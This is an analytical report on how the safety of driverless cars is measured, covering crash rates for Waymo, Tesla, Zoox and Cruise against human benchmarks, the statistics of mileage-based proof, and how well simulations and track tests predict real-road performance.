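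A company would find it hard to hide many injury crashes, because the injured people, other drivers and the police also know about them. Cruise gave NHTSA a false report of a crash despite its legal duty to report honestly, but the crash itself became public the same night. Waymo's mileage is harder for outsiders to check. Still, the whole difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold, which is very unlikely given the number of rides it reports to California's regulator.

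A more substantial objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the safety of today's roads, where such people drive. It also says that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows whether Waymo's cars drive better than a careful person. On Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the human average to match its cars, and some people may well be that good.

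Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though police records didn't give the limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Weighting by location compares driving in the same neighbourhoods, but Waymo's software might route its cars onto quieter streets within them than people use. None of the five areas gets much snow. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates tend to be higher, and its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day.

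The comparison also pools every version of Waymo's software, so a low crash rate in one version could hide a high rate in another. But the overall rate has stayed steady relative to its benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% below the benchmark after 7.1 million miles, 80% below after 127 million, according to Fortune (2026), and 82% below after 271.3 million. More than half of the total miles were driven after the 127-million-mile figure, so recent software can't be much worse on average than earlier software.

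A short-lived fault could still go unnoticed. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate for two weeks while the fleet drove 8 million miles, it would cause about five extra crashes, too few to detect in a total of 180. Waymo tests each version before release to catch such faults, but its long-run crash rate can't show whether those tests work every time.

Waymo doesn't say who was at fault in its crashes, because it considers this a legal question. The comparison is still fair, since the human benchmark also counts everyone involved, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that driverless Waymos were the main cause of 5 of their 64 crashes and possibly of another 5. All ten together amount to about one crash every 5 million miles.

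Those judgements are based on accounts that the companies wrote, and Jang's study gives a reason to be wary of them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Using the companies' accounts of the same crashes, Jang's language model identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they can't correct for details that a company leaves out.

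### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, an article reposted on a forum, lists nine crashes that Tesla reported between July and November of that year. In one, a robotaxi hit a cyclist, and in another, it hit a fixed object at 8 mph and caused a minor injury. Others involved an animal, an SUV in a construction zone and a car reversing at 6 mph. The article estimates from a chart in Tesla's earnings report that the fleet had driven about 500,000 miles, which gives 18 crashes per million miles.

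Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, put Tesla's crash rate at nearly ten times that of people driving alone. Such comparisons are unfair to Tesla if they count every contact in its federal reports but only the human crashes reported to police. In the IIHS study, Austin's police-reported rate was 3.48 crashes per million miles, so Tesla's nine crashes in 500,000 miles make its rate look about five times the human one. But people fail to report about half of their crashes, which would put the true human rate nearer 7. At least one of Tesla's nine crashes happened in a parking lot, and police data usually exclude those. With both corrections, Tesla's rate is a little over twice the human rate. That may still overstate the difference, because the other eight crashes may include contacts too minor for most people to count as crashes.

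Waymo is a better comparison because it files reports under the same order. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's eight crashes outside parking lots work out to 16 per million, even though Tesla reported under the narrower rules of 2025. This suggests that Tesla's cars crashed more often than Waymo's, but the real difference could be small because Tesla had so few crashes and its mileage is a rough estimate. Tesla's safety monitors may also have prevented crashes, in which case the software alone would have crashed more often.

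Tesla's record without monitors looks better. In October 2026, the company claimed 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury. That is encouraging, but human drivers would have had only a few injury crashes over the same distance, and the number depends heavily on the benchmark. Tesla's service also runs at low speeds, which makes an injury less likely in a crash.

The claim also depends on which miles Tesla counts. In July, the company announced 380,000 unsupervised miles and said the only reported incidents were ones in which others had hit a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business. The service had covered about 2.5 million paid miles by then, so people had supervised roughly 85% of them. Electrek reported that the unsupervised total then grew by at least 620,000 miles in about six weeks. The October total covers only driverless miles, so it excludes the injury at 8 mph and the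 two Cybercab crashes that caused injuries with test drivers aboard.

Tesla could settle some of these doubts by publishing its written accounts of its robotaxi crashes. Electrek found that the company had redacted all of them in the federal database, while Waymo and Zoox provided theirs. Teoh and colleagues' method can't be applied to Tesla without these accounts. If other drivers are responsible for most of the crashes, Tesla is withholding evidence in its own favour.

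### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Zoox describes its crashes but doesn't publish how far it drives. Teoh and colleagues found 53 Zoox crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, including those with a human supervisor aboard. They judged that 10 were or might be reportable, and that Zoox's car was or may have been the main cause of one of these. If Zoox drove 1 million miles in that time, it had 10 such crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate in the study. If it drove 10 million, its rate was 1 per million, lower than Waymo's. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so researchers can't tell how often other companies' cars crash.

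Cruise's record shows that other companies can't be assumed to do as well as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues attributed 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes to Cruise's driverless cars, most of them in San Francisco. If those cars drove close to the five million miles Cruise had claimed by October 2023, they crashed about 8 times per million miles, more than three times the study's human rate of 2.4 for the San Francisco area. The comparison is rough, because the mileage is a round number from the company and Cruise drove mostly in the dense city, where people also crash more often. But Waymo's driverless cars had only 1.56 such crashes per million miles in San Francisco.

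Much less is known about the Chinese operators. NHTSA's order doesn't cover the taxi services that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities, and China seems to have no comparable public record of crashes and miles. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need data on their crashes on the same streets, with an estimate of how many go unreported.

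## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe?

By Tesla's own count, its driverless cars had covered 3.11 million miles without injuring anyone by mid-October 2026. That record is strong evidence of safety if human drivers would have had ten injury crashes over the same distance, but very weak evidence if they would probably have had none.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of crashing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through *m* miles is 1 − *r* multiplied by itself *m* times. When *r* is small, that is almost exactly:

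$$P(\text{no crash in } m \text{ miles}) = e^{-rm}$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $rm$ is the average number of crashes expected over that distance. The chance of having no crashes is 37% if that average is one and 5% if it is three.

Statisticians often use 5% as the threshold for ruling out luck. After 3/*r* miles without a crash, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below *r*, because a car with a rate of *r* or higher would get that far without crashing at most 5% of the time. To show that a car crashes less than once per million miles, the company needs 3 million crash-free miles. One crash along the way raises the total to about 4.7 million miles, and a second raises it to about 6.3 million.

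The formula assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate, but a fleet can violate both assumptions. If a fault appears only on ice, no number of miles on dry roads will reveal it. Cars that share software can also crash at the same time, for example after a cyberattack, so a fleet could drive for years without a crash and then have many in one day.

### Kalra and Paddock's three answers

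In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used American rates for 2013, when 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. They asked three questions, and the answers for deaths range from 275 million miles to 11 billion:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
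|---|---:|---:|---:|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the 3/*r* rule. It gives the smallest possible answer because it assumes a perfect record.

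Estimating a rate takes much longer because researchers have to wait for deaths to happen. The margin of error, as a percentage of the count, shrinks only with the square root of the count. Bringing it down to 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur.

The third question requires separating two similar rates. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* is the car's true rate, the distance is:

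$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing the test. In 11.3 billion miles, about 124 people would die at the human rate and 99 at a rate 20% lower. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, the gap is so narrow that the test takes 215 billion miles.

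The death rate with human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was slightly safer than human drivers when the test began might not be by the end.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars were safe by test driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. But Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and calls widespread deployment "the true test". Deployment would give a company enough miles to measure the risk, but would expose the public to that risk in the meantime.

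### Tesla's 3.11 million miles

The Live in the Future blog post *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) pointed out that the 380,000 driverless miles Tesla announced in July were too few to rule out luck. By October the distance was eight times as long, which makes a clean record much harder to attribute to luck.

Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin are 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and 0.17 crashes with a serious injury or death. Tesla also publishes estimates of what human drivers would have done over its 3.11 million miles, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports. The last column gives the chance that drivers crashing at the human rate would have had none:

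| Outcome | Source of human rate | Expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Injury crash | Waymo | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Injury crash | Tesla | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag inflation | Tesla | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.53 | 59% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | Tesla | 0.52 | 59% |

The absence of injuries is therefore informative. Tesla also advertises that its cars haven't hit a pedestrian or cyclist, but people driving the same distance probably wouldn't have either. The same is true of serious injuries. On these figures, Tesla would need to drive nearly 18 million miles without a serious injury to show that its rate is below the human benchmark.

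The injury result also depends on which injuries Tesla counts. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact in the crash, according to Tesla Mag. Tesla gives an example of a crash it left out, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. The SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's benchmark counts every vehicle that made contact during a crash and any injury to anyone involved, so Tesla had at least one injury crash by that definition.

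A single injury crash wouldn't change the conclusion, since human drivers would have had about a 1 in 2,200 chance of doing as well. But Tesla's rule may exclude other injury crashes. If it also excludes cases where someone drives into the back of a robotaxi, it leaves out a large category, since rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. For a fair comparison, the human estimate would have to exclude the same kinds of crash.

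Tesla's definition is broad in one respect, because it includes crashes that happened while a remote operator was helping or controlling the car. The result therefore applies to the software and its remote operators together.

The comparison is also weaker because Waymo's benchmark covers only the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, while about a third of Tesla's miles were in other cities. Live in the Future cites a Reuters report that in several of these cities, Tesla kept to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. If Tesla had no injury crashes, it could still claim to beat human drivers as long as they have more than about 1 injury crash per million miles on the same streets. If it had one, the human rate would have to be above about 1.5. Phoenix's benchmark is 1.95, so Tesla probably beats human drivers on ordinary city streets, but the margin is small if its streets are unusually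 quiet and slow.

Tesla has since claimed a much larger total, announcing 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this included supervised driving. Even if every mile was driverless, the total would be too small to show a lower rate of serious injuries.

### Deaths and Waymo's mileage

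Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first answer. But that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him or her. Neither Waymo drove into the person who died. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 belongs in a different category because Uber's test car had an operator at the wheel.

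There may have been other deaths, but probably not many on the streets that Waymo's safety data cover. Waymo counts about three crashes there that caused a serious injury or death, and that total includes all the fatal ones except any whose severity is still listed as unknown.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with exactly that death rate would have had two or fewer deaths about 43% of the time. If Waymo had two deaths, the confidence interval for its death rate would run from less than a tenth of the human rate to nearly two and a half times it. The human rate is only a rough guide, since it covers every kind of American road and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes but says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant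 comparison.

Waymo couldn't avoid this problem by leaving out deaths its cars didn't cause, because it would have to leave such deaths out of the human benchmark too. If that halved the benchmark, for example, the distance needed with no deaths would double to 550 million miles.

Waymo may not need the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's third answer, though, because that figure is for a car only 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total around the end of 2027.

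### Counting less serious crashes

Minor crashes happen far more often than deaths, so a company can measure their rate sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggests counting all crashes. He argues that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which will keep preventing many crashes from becoming deadly. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, the test would take a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

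His argument assumes that about the same share of crashes will be severe, but that share is lower in Waymo's data. The benchmarks imply that about 1 in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers causes a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes would have been that severe. There were about 3, and the chance of so few at the human rate is less than 1%.

In Waymo's case, injury crashes led to an overestimate of the serious ones. Another car could differ from human drivers in the opposite way, avoiding small bumps in traffic but failing to detect a stopped lorry at 65 mph. Minor crashes are also a poor guide if they mostly happen in situations where nobody could die. According to AutoGuide, Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports have a median speed of 1 mph before impact. They are useful for judging how well the cars handle parking lots, but would be of little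 help in estimating a death rate.

### New software, cities and roads

A company adds up miles over several years while it keeps changing the car. Suppose an old version of its software drives 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and a new version drives 20 million with 1.5. Together they have 180 injury crashes in 270 million miles, or 0.67 per million, the same as Waymo's published rate. But a passenger would be riding with the new version, which has more than twice that rate.

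Waymo defends pooling by arguing that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes each result less certain. It also notes that studies of other safety technology often combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected safety so far, but a passenger wants to know how safe the next ride will be.

A large fleet can test a new version fairly quickly, at least for common outcomes. At 4 million miles a week, six weeks gives 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have 90 injury crashes and 5 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to Waymo's benchmarks, so the company would soon find out if the new version was as dangerous as people. But at Kalra and Paddock's rate, human driving would lead to only about a quarter of a death, so six weeks is far too short to compare deaths.

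Tesla has less mileage to rely on and is planning a bigger change. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) says version 15 of its software will have roughly ten times as many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tesla also plans to use technology from that version to run its robotaxis all night, whereas they previously stopped at 10 p.m. Its existing miles would then come from different software that had never carried passengers overnight.

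Moving to a new city is a smaller change, but Waymo's results by city show how long local evidence takes to build up. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 10 in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. If Waymo's cars crashed at those same rates, the chance of having none would be well under 1% in Los Angeles and about 3% in Austin, but 15% in Atlanta. The Atlanta record alone therefore isn't enough to rule out luck.

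On freeways, the gap is larger still, since Waymo says it has too few miles there for a separate comparison.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about a car except its mileage and crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message to the safety engineers' list, argues that this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions first. Its writer, who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, instead asks how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers had beforehand. This Bayesian method starts with a probability and updates it as evidence comes in.

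Suppose a car's true death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it, and the car drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer kind of car has a 90% chance of doing this, compared with 11% for the more dangerous kind, so the odds that the car is the safer kind rise by a factor of 7.9. Engineers who were 90% sure beforehand that it was the safer kind would now be 98.6% sure, and a sceptic who began at 50% would be at 89%. After only 3.11 million miles without a death, the engineers would be 90.6% sure and the sceptic 51.6%.

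The starting confidence matters a great deal, so it needs its own evidence. Some can come from simulations and track tests, which present dangers far more often than ordinary driving does. Another reason for optimism is that computers can't get drunk, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Driverless cars wouldn't necessarily prevent 41% of deaths, though, because alcohol doesn't always cause the crashes it is involved in, and the cars may make new mistakes.

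Bayesian methods can also allow for changes to the car. If the engineers are 98.6% sure that the old version is the safer kind, and 95% sure that an update hasn't made it dangerous, they can be only about 94% sure of the new version. Until the new version has driven enough miles itself, their confidence in it can't rise above 95%, even if the old one drove a billion miles without a death.

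## How well do test tracks and simulations predict the road?

Track tests and simulations can give engineers some confidence in new software before it has driven many miles. The amount of confidence they justify depends on the reality gap, which is the difference between the car's performance in tests and on the road.

### Kinds of test

On a track, engineers stage conflicts with real vehicles. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo's crews first rehearse with one vehicle moving at a time and mark lines that the other participants must not cross. They use soft dummies where a person would be in danger, but a dummy does only what the crew planned. A track test includes the car's real sensors, computer and brakes, but a crew has time for only a few runs with each software version. Some conflicts are also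 too fast to stage or need something the track lacks, such as a light-rail crossing.

Replaying recorded drives is much cheaper. Engineers feed old sensor recordings to new software and check what it would have done. But recorded road users can't react. If the new version brakes where the original car drove on, the car behind passes straight through it in the replay. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo's engineers address this by simulating the other driver's reaction, so the result depends on their model of how people brake.

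A full simulation generates everything, including road users who react to the car and the readings its sensors would produce. Engineers can change the weather and make the situations as dangerous as they like. Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco, it reran its whole set of conflicts in simulated light fog. But a simulator contains only what someone put into it. If wet tarmac distorts a real lidar's readings but not the simulated one's, the test is easier than the real road. Some simulators skip sensing and give the software the exact position of every object.

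Engineers can also recreate a real crash in a simulator and replace one of the drivers with their software. The danger is realistic, but the details may be inferred from skid marks and witness statements, and these tests cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have had.

In road testing with a safety driver, the traffic and sensor readings are real. But the driver takes over when things look dangerous, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. During 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, Waymo recorded 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Most of the contacts in that road-test result therefore came from simulation. Waymo says in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation alone nor driving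 alone can show that a car is ready.

### Accelerated testing

Showing a car hundreds of dangerous events doesn't reveal how often it will crash on the road, because the engineers chose how many to show. Accelerated testing corrects for that choice. Take a dangerous cut-in, where another driver changes lanes just in front of the car:

1. Engineers estimate how often it happens naturally. Suppose that is once in 100,000 road miles.
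2. They show it to the car far more often, say once in 10 test miles.
3. They divide the natural frequency by the test frequency to get a weight, which is 1/100,000 ÷ 1/10, or 1/10,000.
4. They count the crashes and multiply by the weight. If the car crashes in 2% of the cut-ins, it has one crash per 500 test miles. Multiplying by 1/10,000 gives one crash per 5 million road miles, or 2 per 10 million.

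A company would have to drive about 500 million miles on the road to see 100 of these crashes, compared with 50,000 miles in the test.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. For whole runs in a simulator, the estimated chance of a crash is:

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $P(x_i)$ is the probability that run $i$ would happen in real traffic, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't.

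The estimate can only be as accurate as $P$. If cut-ins really happen once in 20,000 miles, the car will have 10 of these crashes per 10 million miles, but the test will still predict 2. More test runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

A wrong estimate of how often a situation occurs can also lead a company to release the worse of two versions. Suppose engineers believe that, per million miles, other cars cut in 10 times and pedestrians run into the road 20 times. Version A crashes in 2% of the cut-ins and 1% of the pedestrian cases, for a total of 0.4 crashes per million miles. Version B crashes in 1% of the cut-ins and 2% of the pedestrian cases, for a total of 0.5, so the company chooses A. If cut-ins really happen 50 times per million miles, A will have 1.2 crashes per million miles and B only 0.9.

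It is hard to measure how often the most important events happen in real traffic, because recordings often don't include them. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) instead estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a theory of how people make decisions. This provides estimates of the missing frequencies, but makes the weights depend on the theory.

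*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often, in normal traffic, a self-driving car comes within a set time of a collision. It argues that nobody can prove the software always does the right thing, because nobody can define "right" well enough. For example, a car might run a red light to get away from an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on whom the car endangers in the junction.

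Rare events cause trouble in training as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022) call this the "curse of rarity" in a paper of that name. With so few emergencies in the data, the useful signal drowns in noise. When engineers train a neural network, they repeatedly estimate which small changes to its internal numbers would improve it. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the data bears on safety, then under a simplifying assumption about the noise:

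$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}}{\rho}$$

The left side is the variance of the estimate when it includes all the data, and $\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$ is the variance when it leaves out the uneventful moments. If one moment in a million is critical, an estimate that includes all the data needs at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

Liu and Feng therefore suggest training on the critical moments alone. These must include near misses, because a network trained only on crashes can't learn what would have prevented them. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a method called dense reinforcement learning. It cuts the uneventful moments out of the training data and joins the rest, so simulated drivers can learn which manoeuvres best expose a car's weaknesses.

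The curse also affects models of other drivers. If one driver in a million runs a red light at a certain junction and the model puts the rate at three in a million, the error is tiny by the usual measures of accuracy, but the simulated car meets three times as many red-light runners as a real car would.

Long trips add another problem because the weights multiply. Suppose a simulated driver has ten chances to do something risky. Real drivers take each chance 30% of the time, and the test raises this to 60%. A run in which the driver takes all ten has a weight of about 1/1,000, while a run in which the driver takes none has a weight of nearly 270. A few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the result. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few road users.

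Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, keep the weights under control by altering only one vehicle at a time. At each moment, their simulator looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it drive more dangerously. The other vehicles behave naturally, so their probabilities cancel out of the weight. To find the most threatening vehicle, the simulator uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This is a problem if the car fails in situations that are easy for people, because the simulator won't produce those situations any more often than real traffic does.

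### The Michigan tests of Autoware

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies these methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The researchers, most of them from the University of Michigan, gave it two tests in simulation.

The first resembles a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, such as following another car and turning left across traffic, with 783 cases in all. Each case has a risk level based on how hard the car must brake compared with what human drivers do. The researchers left out cases that were trivially easy or impossible, ran each of the others three times, and failed the system on a skill if it had even one collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It failed these eight:

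| Skill | Runs with a collision |
|---|---:|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 3% |
| Turning left without a protected signal | 3% |

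These percentages show where the system is weak. Autoware never hit the pedestrian in 150 runs at a crosswalk, but usually did when there was no crosswalk. The percentages aren't crash rates, because the researchers chose more of the difficult cases and didn't weight them by how often they occur.

The second test estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove laps of a digital copy of Mcity, the university's test facility, among simulated drivers who sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. Without Autoware, this traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. The researchers had adjusted the drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics, so the similar rates are weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. They then made the traffic more dangerous, ran about 3,500 laps and weighted the results to correct for the added danger. Autoware's estimated rate was about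 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

The laps also exposed faults that had not shown up in the exam. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around an approaching vehicle and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware kept going when it had priority and reacted to aggressive drivers only once they were in its way, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

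The roundabout fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. This casts doubt on the exam, which assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones.

In small demonstrations on the real track, the researchers also tested a Tesla with supervised Full Self-Driving against a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, in five cases each. It passed all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

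A Lincoln running Autoware then drove on the track among virtual vehicles. It crashed in several ways, which Liu and colleagues call consistent with the simulation. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late. But the researchers give no crash rate for the track, so we can't tell how accurate the simulated rate was.

In both the simulated laps and the Lincoln, the researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the software the true position of everything around the car. The result therefore covers prediction and planning but not sensing errors, which would probably add crashes.

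These results come from Autoware and don't describe commercial fleets. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is open to researchers, and say it may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. The gap is probably very large, since driverless Waymos had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles in real traffic, compared with about 3,000 per million for Autoware in simulation. The study is more useful for showing that outsiders can test a driving system without access to its code.

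### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has tested its own software against real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The study excluded crashes that had missing records, crashes on roads that had changed too much or had speed limits above 45 mph, and crashes in which neither party was driving an ordinary car or light truck, leaving 72.

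An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other available evidence, without knowing that Waymo was the client. Waymo's engineers then simulated the crashes with their software in place of one driver at a time. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and in the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond.

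If the driver in the original crash was speeding and Waymo's software isn't, the simulated car arrives late and avoids the crash by luck. The engineers therefore adjusted the simulated car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted.

The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's place. When it took the responder's place, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made 4 less severe. In the remaining 3, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash. Waymo announced in *Replaying real life* (2021) that its software had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes, excluding those in which it was hit from behind.

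The perfect score as initiator is less remarkable than it sounds. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted off the road or turned in front of someone, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids these crashes almost by definition. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can't show how often the software would start crashes of a kind that human drivers don't.

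The responder results are a harder test, but they depend on how accurately the crashes were reconstructed. The engineers used only one version of each crash, except where they didn't know when a traffic light had changed. At 40 mph, a car covers about 5 metres in 0.3 seconds, and a police report can easily be wrong by that much. The records mostly left out other traffic, so the simulation may omit a van that hid the turning car in the real crash. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, not below it.

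Some assumptions made the test harder for Waymo. The simulated other driver never braked or swerved, even if the real one had, and the engineers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

The software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without hard braking or sharp steering. Those results would probably hold even if the reconstruction were slightly wrong. The other 12 needed an emergency manoeuvre, and Scanlon and colleagues say some of the margins were small. Errors in the reconstruction could also have made the software look worse than it was, and it might have avoided some of the four crashes it only mitigated. In one of those, it cut its impact speed from 39 mph to 13 mph.

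### Waymo's attentive driver

Many of the drivers in Chandler were impaired, so Waymo also compared its software with NIEON, its model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b \times t_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time between the start of the surprising event and the point where it is unmistakable. It is short if a car swerves sharply into the lane and longer if it drifts in. Engineers find $a$ and $b$ from recordings of drivers who were watching the road. A smaller $a$ describes a driver who reacts faster, and Waymo holds its software to a faster reaction standard for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

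Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON through the 16 Chandler conflicts that had required an emergency response. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with NIEON's 84%, and did better in every case.

A difference of two crashes is small, and Waymo built the software, the simulator and the reference driver. The 84% may be more informative, because it suggests that constant attention alone, which a computer can maintain but no human driver does, would have prevented most of the harm.

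Like Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica, this one doesn't test whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position set by Waymo's software.

This can have odd effects when the software changes. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, although it was driving more cautiously. The reference driver also had more collisions, because its starting conditions had changed, and the release still met Waymo's standard.

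### Measuring the reality gap

The most direct way to check a simulator against reality is to run the same software through the same event in the simulator and in a real car. Before starting driverless service in a new place, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated conflicts on a track, using soft dummies. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator's results are conservative.

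That is useful evidence, but the standard is loose. If the simulated car hit the dummy in scenarios 1 to 5 and the real car hit it in scenarios 6 to 10, the totals would match, and the simulator could pass despite getting 10 of the 70 results wrong. The 70 scenarios are also a small part of a library of more than 13,000, and they include only targets that a car can safely hit, which rules out fast cars running red lights.

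Waymo also ran its whole simulated evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but not that its results match real driving.

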